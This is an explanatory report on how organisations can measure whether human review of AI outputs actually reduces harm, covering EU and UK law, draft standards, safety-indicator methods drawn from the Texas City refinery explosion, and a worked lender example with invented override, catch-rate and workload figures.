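# Measuring Whether Human Oversight of AI Works: Risk Indicators, Targets and Periodic Reviews in Organisations

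## What human oversight programmes do and what counts as effective

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to monitor an AI system and intervene when its outputs or actions create risk. Examples include a radiologist correcting an AI-written scan report and a credit officer reading an AI loan recommendation before the bank acts on it. An organisation that oversees many systems needs roles, procedures, tools, training and reporting to coordinate this work, and these make up its oversight programme. A reviewer is the person who checks a particular output or action and can change or stop it.

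Companies and legislators now rely on human oversight programmes, sometimes as the last safeguard against a faulty output hurting someone. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. Crick (2026) quotes this passage with approval in *Human rights in the loop*, which he wrote in a personal capacity, though he advises the UK government on science. He adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on an independent judgement, and must be able to do so in the time available.

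An organisation can use a staff list to prove that it has people overseeing its AI. To prove anything more, it needs measurements, and it has to decide what oversight is supposed to achieve before choosing them.

### A definition that turns on harm

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight in a way that organisations can use, as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Under this definition, one or more people monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany and draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law.

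The word "deliberate" excludes a clerk who happens to notice an odd result. For the clerk's checking to count as oversight, someone must have assigned it and provided the training and authority to do it. "Sufficiently" implies that some risk will remain, so Gaube and colleagues place oversight within a larger system of risk management.

Oversight is defined as effective to the extent that harms from the AI system become less likely and less severe. The definition doesn't specify a baseline for comparison. The natural one is the same system doing the same job without oversight, which most organisations never observe. This accounts for much of the difficulty in measuring oversight.

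The least demanding way for people to reduce harm from an AI system is handover, where a person takes control once the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is harder because the person must notice a bad output while the system continues to run normally. Gaube and colleagues rank what they call synergy as the most demanding. In synergy, people correct the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone, so that person and system together outperform either alone. An accurate measure of oversight must therefore also count the harm reviewers cause by overturning good outputs, which is easy to overlook.

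The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces data protection rules in the EU's own institutions, distinguishes "meaningful" from "effective" oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Oversight is meaningful when a person takes an active part that improves decisions and is in a position to monitor the system in substance. It is effective when that involvement has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. The definitions overlap, since both involve better decisions, but an organisation can examine a reviewer's position and powers without the outcome data it would need to show that oversight is effective.

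Oversight also happens at different distances from the individual case. Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three layers:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do damage. The radiologist correcting one patient's report belongs here.
- Systemic oversight looks across many outputs and changes the system or the work around it. A developer who spots a model's accuracy drifting over some weeks, and retrains it, is doing this.
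- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining.

One person may fill several of these roles. A radiologist who overrides a report can also report recurring errors to the people who maintain the model. If nobody reports these errors, reviewers may correct the same mistake hundreds of times without anyone fixing its cause. The EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. But an organisation that collects its reviewers' results every quarter and acts on them is already practising systemic oversight, so its measurement programme is part of the oversight it measures.

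### Four claims and the evidence for each

An organisation that says it has human oversight may be making any of four claims. They differ in strength, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Oversight is in place | Named reviewers, a written procedure, and a working control with which they can change or stop an output |
| Oversight is well designed | An analysis, backed by trials, showing that reviewers have the information, time, skill and authority to catch the errors that matter |
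| Oversight operates as designed | Records from live use: which cases people reviewed before the output took effect, how long they took, what they changed, and who responded to alerts |
| Oversight reduces harm | A comparison of how often and how badly things go wrong with the oversight and without it |

Evidence that oversight is in place does not show that it is well designed, as the British school exams of 2020 illustrate. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm. A check on whether an outside body existed and met would have found no problem.

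Oversight can also be badly designed in how it divides the work. When Gaube and colleagues tried out their documentation template on a hiring system, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that each would leave the problem to the other. Writing down who decides what, and when, revealed this risk before any case went wrong. Such documentation is appropriate evidence about the design, but it cannot show what the two overseers will do when they are busy.

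The largest gap is between oversight that operates as designed and oversight that reduces harm. A reviewer can open and read every case, spend the prescribed time on it, sign it off, and still miss the errors. One well-documented reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists, working as instructed, read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions beside them. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

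The EDPS's other example is weaker evidence of automation bias. In 2017, Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the tool, which the EDPS calls a classic case of automation bias. It may have been, but officers would also frequently agree with a tool that was usually right. The mammography experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong. Anyone who wants to demonstrate automation bias in a live programme needs to know that too.

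Accountants have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In the United States, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) publishes a widely used framework for internal control, the checks that keep a company's operations, reporting and legal compliance in order. Under the 2013 edition, a control system is effective only if its components are "present and functioning" and work together. Components are present if they exist in the system's design and implementation, and functioning if they continue to exist in its operation and conduct.

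Of the four claims in the table, "present" covers the first two and "functioning" covers the third. COSO also covers the fourth, since it defines an effective system as one that reduces the risk of missing an objective to an acceptable level. But an assessor infers this largely from the other findings. For many financial controls, that inference is direct. If two people must sign each payment above a limit, and two people do, an unauthorised payment becomes harder to make. The inference is much less direct for AI review, because the control is a judgement, which can be made on schedule and still be wrong. An auditor who uses the COSO wording for AI oversight therefore needs separate evidence about errors and harm.

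Gaube and colleagues warn that if an organisation skips that evidence, its overseers can create an illusion of control. When something fails, the organisation may then blame the individual reviewer, who was responsible for preventing the harm but lacked the means to do so.

### The example lender and the basic measures

The calculations use an invented lender that receives 10,000 AI loan recommendations a quarter, each either to approve or to decline. Of these, 5% are wrong, meaning that a careful reading of the full file under the lender's own credit policy would lead to the opposite answer. Ten reviewers each have 200 minutes a day for review over 60 working days. That gives them 120,000 minutes in total, or 12 minutes a case if they review every case. A real lender would not know the true error rate, but the example fixes it so that the lender's records can be compared with it.

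So 500 recommendations a quarter are wrong and 9,500 are correct. Three rates describe what reviewers do with them:

- The override rate is the share of reviewed AI outputs that reviewers change or reject, whether rightly or wrongly.
- The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers correct or stop.
- The false override rate is the share of correct AI outputs that reviewers wrongly change or reject.

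The lender can take only the override rate straight from its system logs, because the other two require someone to know which recommendations were wrong. Suppose reviewers see all 10,000 cases and change 600 of them. Here are two invented quarters that fit that description.

| Invented figures for the example lender | Quarter A | Quarter B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations changed (of 500) | 400 | 100 |
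| Correct recommendations changed (of 9,500) | 200 | 500 |
| Override rate | 6% | 6% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 20% |
| False override rate | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 300 | 900 |

Without review, the lender would have made 500 wrong decisions in each quarter. The reviewers reduced that number to 300 in quarter A but increased it to 900 in quarter B. A manager who sees only the override rate cannot tell the two quarters apart.

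Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, a term from the psychology of perception. In such a task, a person watches for a faint signal against noise, and their performance depends on both how often they notice real signals and how often they raise the alarm when there is none. In oversight, the catch rate measures how often reviewers catch wrong outputs, and the false override rate measures how often they override correct ones. It is easy to score well on either rate alone, because a reviewer can catch every error by rejecting everything or avoid false overrides by approving everything.

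The definition of effectiveness covers the severity of harm as well as its frequency, so counting wrong decisions is not enough. Declining a creditworthy applicant and approving someone who cannot repay are both errors, but they harm different people by different amounts.

Managers use such measures as key performance indicators (KPIs), which show how far the programme meets a stated objective, and as key risk indicators (KRIs), which show that oversight is becoming more likely to fail. The same measure can be either, depending on what the manager uses it to find out, although people often sort measures into two lists as if each could be only one.

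Coverage is the share of AI outputs or actions requiring human review that received it before taking effect. Suppose the lender's objective is 99% coverage over the quarter, and it achieves 99.2%. Used as a KPI, coverage is on target. But suppose the weekly figure also fell from 99.9% in the first week to 98.3% in the twelfth. With about 833 recommendations arriving each week, some 14 loans went through without review in that last week. Used as a KRI, the same measure shows that the reviewers are falling behind while the lender is still meeting its quarterly objective.

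A warning helps only if somebody has to respond to it. That is the job of a threshold, a value of an indicator that triggers an action agreed in advance. The lender might decide that any week below 98.5% obliges the head of the review team to bring in more staff or hold back new recommendations. The agreement in advance matters because, in the week itself, there will always be a reason to wait for next week's figure. (These coverage figures are invented as well.)

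### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on human oversight of AI, and its main provisions on the subject are Articles 14 and 26. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, so the example lender's system would be covered if the lender served consumers in the EU. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German electrical engineering association VDE, distinguishes providers' design and information duties from deployers' operational duties.

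Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it during use. The provider is the firm that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. The provider builds the necessary measures into the product or identifies measures for its customer to carry out.

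Under Article 26, the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A lender that buys its model is a deployer, and one that builds its own has the provider's duties as well.

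The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that the start of these high-risk obligations has moved to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law.

McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly how to provide such a person or enforce the duty. This overstates the gap in the Act, since Article 14 is specific about what the overseer must be able to do, but she has a point about measurement. Neither article sets a catch rate, an error rate or any other result that oversight must achieve, or requires the deployer to calculate one. Most of their content concerns whether oversight is in place and well designed, though the duties to monitor and keep logs produce some evidence of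 how it operates. Article 14's stated aim is to reduce risk, but it does not require proof that a given programme has done so.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, issued a guideline with practical recommendations on human oversight in December 2025 (AESIA, 2025). The guideline is meant for use until European standards arrive, and AESIA said it would revise the text once the EU had amended the Act.

The UK addresses human oversight through data protection law. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. If such a decision is significant, the organisation must tell people about it, let them make representations, and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, says in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* that reviewers should take an active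 part rather than make a token gesture, weigh the recommendation against all the available data, and have both the authority and the competence to go against it. The ICO put this guidance under review when the 2025 Act became law, so a compliance team should check for a newer version before copying its wording.

The ICO's criteria describe how a reviewer works, and an organisation can meet them without knowing what share of the AI's errors its reviewers catch. Measurement still has legal value, because a lender whose reviewers agree with the AI every time, after a few seconds on each file, will struggle to argue that a human took part in the decision. The EDPS similarly recommends, though not as legal interpretation, that where operators rely heavily on a system's suggestions, the deployer should presume that the system is deciding on its own and organise its oversight accordingly.

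### Two draft standards

Technical standards usually supply the detail that legislation leaves out. For human oversight, the European candidate is prEN 18229-3, where "prEN" marks a draft European standard. The Spanish guideline and the VDE article are older and refer readers to Part 1 of the series for human oversight, which is now covered in Part 3. DIN published the German edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, with a public comment period until 7 October. The committee may still change the draft before a final version appears.

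The contents list that DIN published divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Other clauses cover the time available to react, overloaded overseers, cases where no human could intervene in real time, testing for automation bias, and reviewing oversight assignments. No heading mentions measuring effectiveness, or indicators and targets for it. The bias test comes closest, and it could be quite demanding, since a proper test has to include cases where the AI is wrong. But a provider might run the test once before release and learn nothing about how a customer's reviewers perform two years later.

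The draft standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to the scope statement in BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing of the same document. One clause covers measures that the deployer carries out, but a lender using a bought-in model will probably still have to design its own measurement programme.

ISO/IEC 42105 is the international counterpart and is separate from ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. National catalogues also list it as a draft. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists a comment period that ended on 16 February 2026, and BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is dated 24 November 2025. Anyone citing the standard in a contract should first check ISO's own catalogue for a final edition. In ISO's usage,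 "guidance" in the title means that the document contains recommendations and no requirements, so even a final edition under that title would not oblige an organisation to measure whether its oversight works.

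## Choosing indicators from the ways oversight fails

The laws and draft standards described above leave each organisation to choose its own indicators. It is tempting to begin with whatever the AI system already logs and chart the figures that are easiest to get. A more reliable procedure begins with the harm and comes to the data last:

1. Name the harm that oversight should prevent.
2. State what a reviewer must notice and do to prevent it.
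3. List the ways in which each of those steps can fail.
4. Give each critical step one early-warning measure, which shows that the step is getting weaker, and one outcome measure, which shows that it has failed.

The pairing of measures comes from the chemical industry, where an easily collected figure can improve while the main danger goes unwatched.

### Texas City and the paired-indicator method

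On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a processing unit when flammable liquid overfilled a distillation tower, escaped through a stack and ignited. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the tower held 158 feet of liquid sixteen minutes before the explosion, while the control system showed the operators 7.9 feet.

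BP's managers relied on a misleading figure too. They judged safety largely by the rate of personal injuries, which had been improving. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken this improvement for evidence of acceptable process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and dangerous releases (Izundu, *Oil & Gas Journal*, January 2007). The panel accepted that personal safety had improved. But better handrails and boots can prevent falls without making a distillation tower less likely to overflow.

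Other signs included 23 deaths at the refinery in the 30 years before the explosion and many releases of hazardous materials, according to investigators' findings quoted in ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007). BP tracked some measures relevant to process safety, as a US Department of Energy advisory (2007) notes, but its use of injury rates still made the risk harder to see. Adding a better measure may therefore achieve little if managers keep judging by the familiar one. The CSB later found a similar focus on injury rates at BP and its drilling contractor before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, according to EHS Today's *CSB Critical Lessons from 2005 BP Texas City Refinery Explosion Ignored*.

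An oversight programme can mistakenly judge its success by the share of reviewers who have completed their training, or the number of reviews they have signed off. Both figures can be accurate and rising while reviewers miss most of the AI's errors.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) was already working on an alternative. Its guide *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254) came out in 2006, a year after Texas City, but the foreword traces the work to an earlier investigation at another BP site, Grangemouth in Scotland. HSE asks companies to give every critical safety control a "leading" and a "lagging" indicator, a combination it calls dual assurance. The leading indicator is a routine check that people are carrying out the key activities as intended. The lagging indicator shows when the control has failed to achieve its intended result.

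A plant's maintenance programme, for example, is meant to ensure that no safety-critical equipment breaks down through wear, so the lagging indicator counts such breakdowns. The leading indicator is the percentage of safety-critical equipment that staff inspected on schedule. HSE sets the lagging indicator first because a team has to define success before it can tell which activities produce it. Lagging indicators can also count near misses in which an important control failed.

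The two indicators are most useful when they disagree. If inspections are late but nothing breaks, HSE suspects that the company is measuring an activity too far removed from the one that matters. If inspections are on time and equipment keeps breaking, the maintenance programme probably doesn't work. This second diagnosis applies well to AI review. If reviewers spend the prescribed time on each case and wrong recommendations still get through, giving them more time is unlikely to help. The first diagnosis needs more caution because HSE also points out that chance often decides whether a failure is minor or catastrophic, so a few months without incident may just be luck.

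Companies told HSE that the method had given them more assurance and let them drop irrelevant reporting, but this is testimony, not a controlled comparison. Texas City shows what can go wrong with a badly chosen indicator, but not that a good pair would have prevented the explosion. The industry did adopt the idea. The CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* recounts that the American Petroleum Institute published a standard in 2010 with four tiers of leading and lagging indicators, two suitable for national public reporting and two for use inside a plant. BP's board began to track leaks, fires and overdue inspections.

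Choosing indicators is harder for AI oversight than for refinery safety because failures are harder to see. Refinery staff usually know when there has been a fire, but a wrong loan decision looks like a right one until somebody rereads the file. Outcome measures for oversight therefore take more work, and an organisation can produce fewer of them.

### What COSO and NIST add

COSO, whose control framework appears above, also commissioned *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management* (Beasley, Branson and Hancock, 2010), which includes an example from customer credit. A company that counts the debts it has written off learns about losses that have already happened. It may see which of its 25 largest customers are heading for trouble if it follows their financial results.

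To find such measures, Beasley and colleagues start with a damaging event and trace the events that led to it back to the root cause. An indicator close to the root cause gives managers more time to respond. One of their examples is a restaurant chain that watches petrol prices, because families who pay more for petrol eat out less.

This advice is in tension with HSE's warning about measures that are too far from the control. The earlier an indicator comes in the chain of events, the more has to happen before the feared event follows, and the more false alarms managers should expect. The example lender could get months of notice by tracking forecasts of loan demand, but higher demand weakens review only if the lender fails to add reviewers. Comparing the work waiting with the reviewers available gives less notice but is a much better guide to whether review is weakening. For oversight, this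 second kind of measure is usually better, since managers can move staff within days.

SP 800-55, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide to measuring information security, groups measures by what they assess. Implementation measures show how far an organisation has put its controls in place, effectiveness measures show whether the controls work as intended, and impact measures show what they contribute to the organisation's mission. For AI oversight, these might be, respectively, the share of reviewers with working override rights, the rate at which reviewers catch errors, and the reduction in unaffordable loans.

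HSE's pairs sort measures by when they change, whereas NIST's categories sort them by what they are evidence of. An organisation can therefore follow HSE's method faithfully and still have no impact measure, so a finished set of indicators is worth checking against NIST's categories.

### From the harm to the reviewer's task

The two main harms in the lender example are lending to someone who cannot repay and refusing someone who can. The lender needs to describe each in enough detail to show what a reviewer would have to do about it.

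Suppose a loan applicant lost her job six weeks ago. The AI relies on her annual income and recommends approval, but her latest bank statement shows that her salary payments have stopped. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. To monitor, the reviewer must compare the recommendation with the bank statement and notice the missing salary. To assess risk, the reviewer must judge whether the applicant can still afford the loan under the lender's credit policy. The reviewer must then decide to decline the loan or ask for more evidence, and intervene by entering that decision before the money goes out.

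An instruction such as "Review the recommendation carefully" would have been too vague to measure. Once the lender has written the task out as specific steps, it can ask what would stop a competent person from completing each one.

### The failure list

Gaube and colleagues give five conditions for successful monitoring and intervention. The relevant information must be available, and the reviewer must detect the warning sign in it, interpret that sign correctly, and be able to act. The intervention must also be feasible in the circumstances.

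Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, approach the problem through the person doing the overseeing. They argue that she is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what would reduce the risk.
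- Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a mind-numbing task can prevent.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests.

The two lists overlap, and the table combines them for the lender's case.

| Condition that fails | How it could fail for the applicant who lost her job | Condition in Sterz and colleagues |
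|---|---|---|
| Information available | The latest bank statement is missing from the reviewer's screen | Epistemic access |
| Sign detected | The reviewer is tired and overlooks the missing salary | Epistemic access, self-control |
| Sign interpreted | The reviewer sees the gap but assumes that the AI allowed for it | Epistemic access |
| Reviewer able to act | The reviewer lacks permission to decline a loan of this size, or earns a bonus for approvals | Causal power, fitting intentions |
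| Intervention feasible | The money goes out before the reviewer can enter a change | Causal power |

Every row would appear in the lender's log as an accepted recommendation, but the remedies have little in common. A missing statement is a fault in the software, while a reviewer who trusts the AI too readily may need training or a different way of working. It therefore helps that Gaube and colleagues split knowledge into three conditions. Sterz and colleagues usefully treat attention and motivation as separate conditions. Gaube and colleagues include these under detection and the ability to act, where a manager could easily miss them and order another training course.

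Sterz and colleagues also warn about "pseudo-options", where a person only seems to have influence. Their examples include a broken stop button and a workplace where others ignore the person's actions by default. At the lender, an overnight data transfer might restore the AI's original answer after a reviewer has changed it, without the reviewer knowing.

Reviewers may lack motivation to intervene because they also have a sales target, or because they must file a report after every override. Sterz and colleagues suggest that the reporting requirement could plausibly lead reviewers to let doubtful cases pass, but they don't measure how often this happens. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants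 often tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred other approaches, such as concentrating on borderline cases or on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The study's four small workshops can't show how often professional reviewers favour easy cases, but if an organisation lets reviewers pick their own cases, the hard ones may go unchecked.

### Eight indicators for the example lender

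Measuring every possible failure would be a mistake. HSE warns that busy managers lose interest in a long list of indicators, and recommends concentrating on activities that must go right every time, that people perform most often, or that tend to deteriorate. Some failures are also easier to prevent than to monitor. If the lender stops its software from opening a case until the required documents are there, it needs no indicator for missing documents.

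That leaves four critical steps: a reviewer sees the case in time, spots the error, acts on it, and the change takes effect. The first shows how an early warning works. Suppose that a careful review takes 11 minutes. The 833 or so cases that arrive each week then need about 9,160 minutes, and ten reviewers have 10,000, so the workload ratio is 92%. If two reviewers fall ill, the team has only 8,000 minutes and the ratio rises to 115%. About 106 cases will then go unreviewed that week unless reviewers hurry. If they do hurry, coverage will look perfect and only the workload ratio will show the strain. (All of these figures, like the indicators below, are invented for the example.)

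Three of the indicators depend on seeded errors or blind re-review. A seeded error is a case with a known error, placed in a reviewer's queue to test whether the reviewer catches it. A blind re-review is a second judgement of a case by someone who sees neither the AI output nor the first reviewer's decision. The lender's quality team, which is separate from the reviewers, runs both.

| Step | Indicator | Formula | Data source | Owner | Frequency |
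|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case seen in time | Workload ratio (early warning) | Review minutes needed ÷ reviewer minutes available | Case queue, staff rota, quality team's timings | Head of review team | Weekly |
| Case seen in time | Coverage (outcome) | Cases reviewed before taking effect ÷ cases requiring review | Review and payment timestamps | Head of lending operations | Weekly |
| Error spotted | Seeded-error catch rate (early warning) | Seeded errors caught ÷ seeded errors placed | Quality team's test log | Head of review team | Monthly |
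| Error spotted | Wrong decisions after review (outcome) | Wrong final decisions ÷ decisions in a random sample | Blind re-review | Chief risk officer | Quarterly |
| Reviewer acts | Extra time per override (early warning) | Median minutes to enter a change − median minutes to enter an acceptance | Software timestamps | Manager of the review software | Monthly |
| Reviewer acts | Abandoned corrections (outcome) | Final decisions that followed a wrong AI output ÷ cases where the reviewer's first answer was right and the AI's wrong | Log of first answers, blind re-review | Chief risk officer | Quarterly |
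| Change takes effect | Override test (early warning) | Test overrides that reached the payment system ÷ test overrides entered | IT test record | Head of IT | Monthly |
| Change takes effect | Lost overrides (outcome) | Overrides missing from the final decision ÷ all overrides | Comparison of review log with decisions sent | Head of lending operations | Weekly |

To detect abandoned corrections, where a reviewer had the right answer but gave it up after seeing the AI recommendation, the lender needs a record of what the reviewer thought beforehand. In one in twenty cases, picked at random, the software therefore hides the recommendation until the reviewer has entered a first answer. Sterz and colleagues discuss this order of work as a way to protect independent judgement. The lender will get about 500 such cases a quarter, but only about 25 will involve a wrong recommendation, so the chief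 risk officer should read those cases individually and give little weight to the percentage.

A reviewer who rejects everything will catch every seeded error, but the measure of wrong decisions after review also counts the good recommendations they overturned, which the blind re-review identifies. In the two invented quarters described earlier, the rate of wrong decisions after review was 3% in quarter A and 9% in quarter B, compared with 5% for the AI alone. If reviewers do well on seeded errors but this rate is high, the seeded errors are probably easier to spot than the real ones. A worse AI model would also raise the rate, so the quality team should report the catch rate and false override rate from the same sample.

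The owner in each row is the person who has to respond when the indicator changes. HSE suggests that a single person collect the data, report deviations and present each pair together on one sheet. The eight indicators cover NIST's implementation and effectiveness categories, but not impact. They don't measure how much financial harm the review prevents, which requires a separate comparison and more time.

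### When to reject an indicator

An organisation will always have more candidate indicators than it can use. It can ask each indicator's proposed owner what they would do if the figure doubled or halved next month. If they would only "look into it", the organisation should probably drop the indicator. HSE says there is little point in collecting information if nobody follows up the deviations. The number of reviewer logins fails this test, and the average length of reviewers' written comments usually does too.

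A candidate indicator is also unsuitable for guiding the programme if it changes only after the harm has occurred. Loan defaults, for example, may appear a year or more after a bad approval, by which time the same fault could have affected thousands of other applicants. Default figures also miss wrongful refusals, because someone who didn't get a loan can't default on it. The lender should reserve these figures for judging its long-run results. Outcome measures in the table can still pass this test if the lender acts on them quickly. For instance, it can re-read sampled cases within a few days and correct many wrong decisions before they do much damage.

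The last reason to reject an indicator is that the people being measured control the figure. A box that reviewers tick to confirm that they read the whole file shows only that they ticked it. Reviewers can also raise or lower the override rate at will, though the lender may still log it as a prompt for questions.

People can influence an indicator of their own work in less obvious ways than ticking a box. In the week when two reviewers were ill, the workload ratio was 115%, based on the quality team's timing of 11 minutes for a careful review. If the head of the review team had been free to set that figure at nine minutes, the ratio would have been 94% and raised no alarm, although the reviewers would have been just as overstretched. Beasley and colleagues say the people who manage a risk are the least objective source of data about it, but accept that sometimes no other source exists. In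 that case, someone outside the team should check a sample of the figures. For similar reasons, HSE wants the management team, rather than the person responsible for the activity, to decide how far an indicator may slip before management must step in.

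## What routine records show: coverage, override rates, review time and workload

Most review software already records who opened a case, when they opened it and what they decided. An organisation can analyse these logs cheaply, and they cover every case, whereas seeded errors and blind re-review cover only a sample. A manager can often use the logs to prove that a review was too late or too fast to be useful, but it is much harder to prove that a review was good, because the logs don't contain the right answer to each case.

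An organisation can usually calculate seven measures from its logs and case files.

| Measure | Formula | What a change may mean | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Cases reviewed before taking effect ÷ cases requiring review | A fall: reviewers are behind, or the software lets cases through | Whether anyone read the cases |
| Override rate | Outputs changed or rejected ÷ outputs reviewed | A fall: the AI has improved, reviewers have stopped looking, or overriding has become harder | Whether the overrides were right |
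| Review time | Median minutes from opening a case to deciding it | A fall: practice, easier cases or skimming | Whether the reviewer was paying attention |
| Cases per reviewer | Cases reviewed in a day ÷ reviewers at work that day | A rise: more cases, fewer staff or quicker reviews | How hard the cases were |
| Difference between reviewers | Highest − lowest override rate among reviewers with similar cases | A rise: standards have drifted apart, or someone has stopped checking | Which reviewer is right |
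| Escalation rate | Cases passed to a senior colleague ÷ cases reviewed | A fall: clearer cases, more confident reviewers or discouragement | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Reversal rate | Decisions reversed on appeal ÷ appeals decided | A rise: worse decisions, or a stricter appeal panel | Errors that nobody appealed |

### Coverage depends on what counts as a review

In the earlier example, the lender's coverage fell because reviewers could not keep up. Coverage can also change when the reviewers' work stays the same. Suppose they review 7,920 of the quarter's 10,000 recommendations in time, all for larger loans, so coverage is 79.2%. If the lender then exempts the 2,000 smallest loans from review, the same 7,920 reviews give coverage of 99%. (All the lender's figures in this section are invented.) The exemption may be sensible, since a small loan can do less damage, but anyone reading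 the chart needs to know that the rule changed. It helps to report, next to coverage, the share of all recommendations that people reviewed.

Some organisations deliberately review only a sample of decisions. The EDPS accepts that this may be the only practical option for high-volume work such as welfare payments. But it notes that the decisions have already taken effect by the time they are reviewed, and that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed. These reviews can help developers improve the system, but they don't count towards coverage.

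Software typically logs a case as reviewed when somebody presses a button, which can also inflate coverage. If a reviewer can select fifty cases and approve them with one click, all fifty will count as reviewed even if nobody opened a file. At a minimum, the lender should count only the cases that a reviewer opened individually.

### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose two teams at the lender separately review the same 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 are wrong. Each team overrides 400.

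| Invented figures for the example lender | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations changed (of 500) | 350 | 50 |
| Correct recommendations changed (of 9,500) | 50 | 350 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Catch rate | 70% | 10% |

Team A catches seven times as many errors as Team B, and the lender's log contains 400 overrides for each. The reason is clear once the override rate is split into its parts:

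Override rate = (error rate × catch rate) + ((1 − error rate) × false override rate)

The two parts are 3.5% and 0.5% for Team A, and 0.5% and 3.5% for Team B. The log records only the total, which is 4% for both teams, so a lender couldn't work out the two parts even if it knew its AI's error rate.

The equation does set a ceiling on the catch rate, which can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate, because every error caught requires an override. At the lender, that ceiling is 4% ÷ 5%, or 80%. If the override rate fell to 1%, reviewers could catch at most 20% of the errors, however well they chose their overrides. A very low override rate is therefore a bad sign if there is independent reason to think that the AI is wrong more often than that. No single range of override rates suits every system, since 1% would be alarming at this lender but could be ideal for an AI that is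 wrong in 1% of cases.

Kovrr's *Human in the Loop* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI governance software, claims that an override rate near zero means either a perfect model or an absent reviewer. It can also mean that the reviewer sees errors but lacks the permission or confidence to correct them. The post also treats a falling override rate as a visible sign of automation bias, although the rate would also fall if developers fixed the errors that reviewers reported. Its advice to read the override rate together with review time is better, because a very low rate combined with very short reviews is much stronger evidence of inadequate review than either figure alone.

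### What the AI's confidence adds

Many AI systems attach a confidence level to each output. This confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that about one in five recommendations is wrong at 80% confidence and one in a hundred at 99%. If reviewers are finding real errors, they should therefore override less often as confidence rises.

Suppose the lender's AI uses three confidence levels, and each team's catch rate and false override rate do not vary by level. The 400 overrides would then be distributed as follows.

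| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Wrong | Team A overrides | Team B overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,600 | 320 | 231 (14.4%) | 79 (4.9%) |
| 95% | 2,400 | 120 | 96 (4.0%) | 96 (4.0%) |
| 99% | 6,000 | 60 | 73 (1.2%) | 225 (3.8%) |

Team A's override rate is about twelve times higher at the lowest confidence level than at the highest. Team B's rate hardly varies with confidence, which suggests its overrides have little to do with where the errors are. The lender can see this difference without knowing whether any particular override was right.

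A steep pattern is weaker evidence than a flat one, though. A team that never read a file could match Team A's number of overrides at each confidence level by picking cases at random. Its pattern would look the same, but it would catch only about 52 of the 500 errors. Reviewers who can see the confidence score may drift towards this by doubting outputs simply because the score is low. Kovrr warns that showing the score invites deference, while the EDPS recommends showing it to help people judge how reliable an output is. The lender could test the effect by hiding the score in a random share of cases. If reviewers are finding errors in the files, their overrides in those cases should still be concentrated where the AI's confidence is low.

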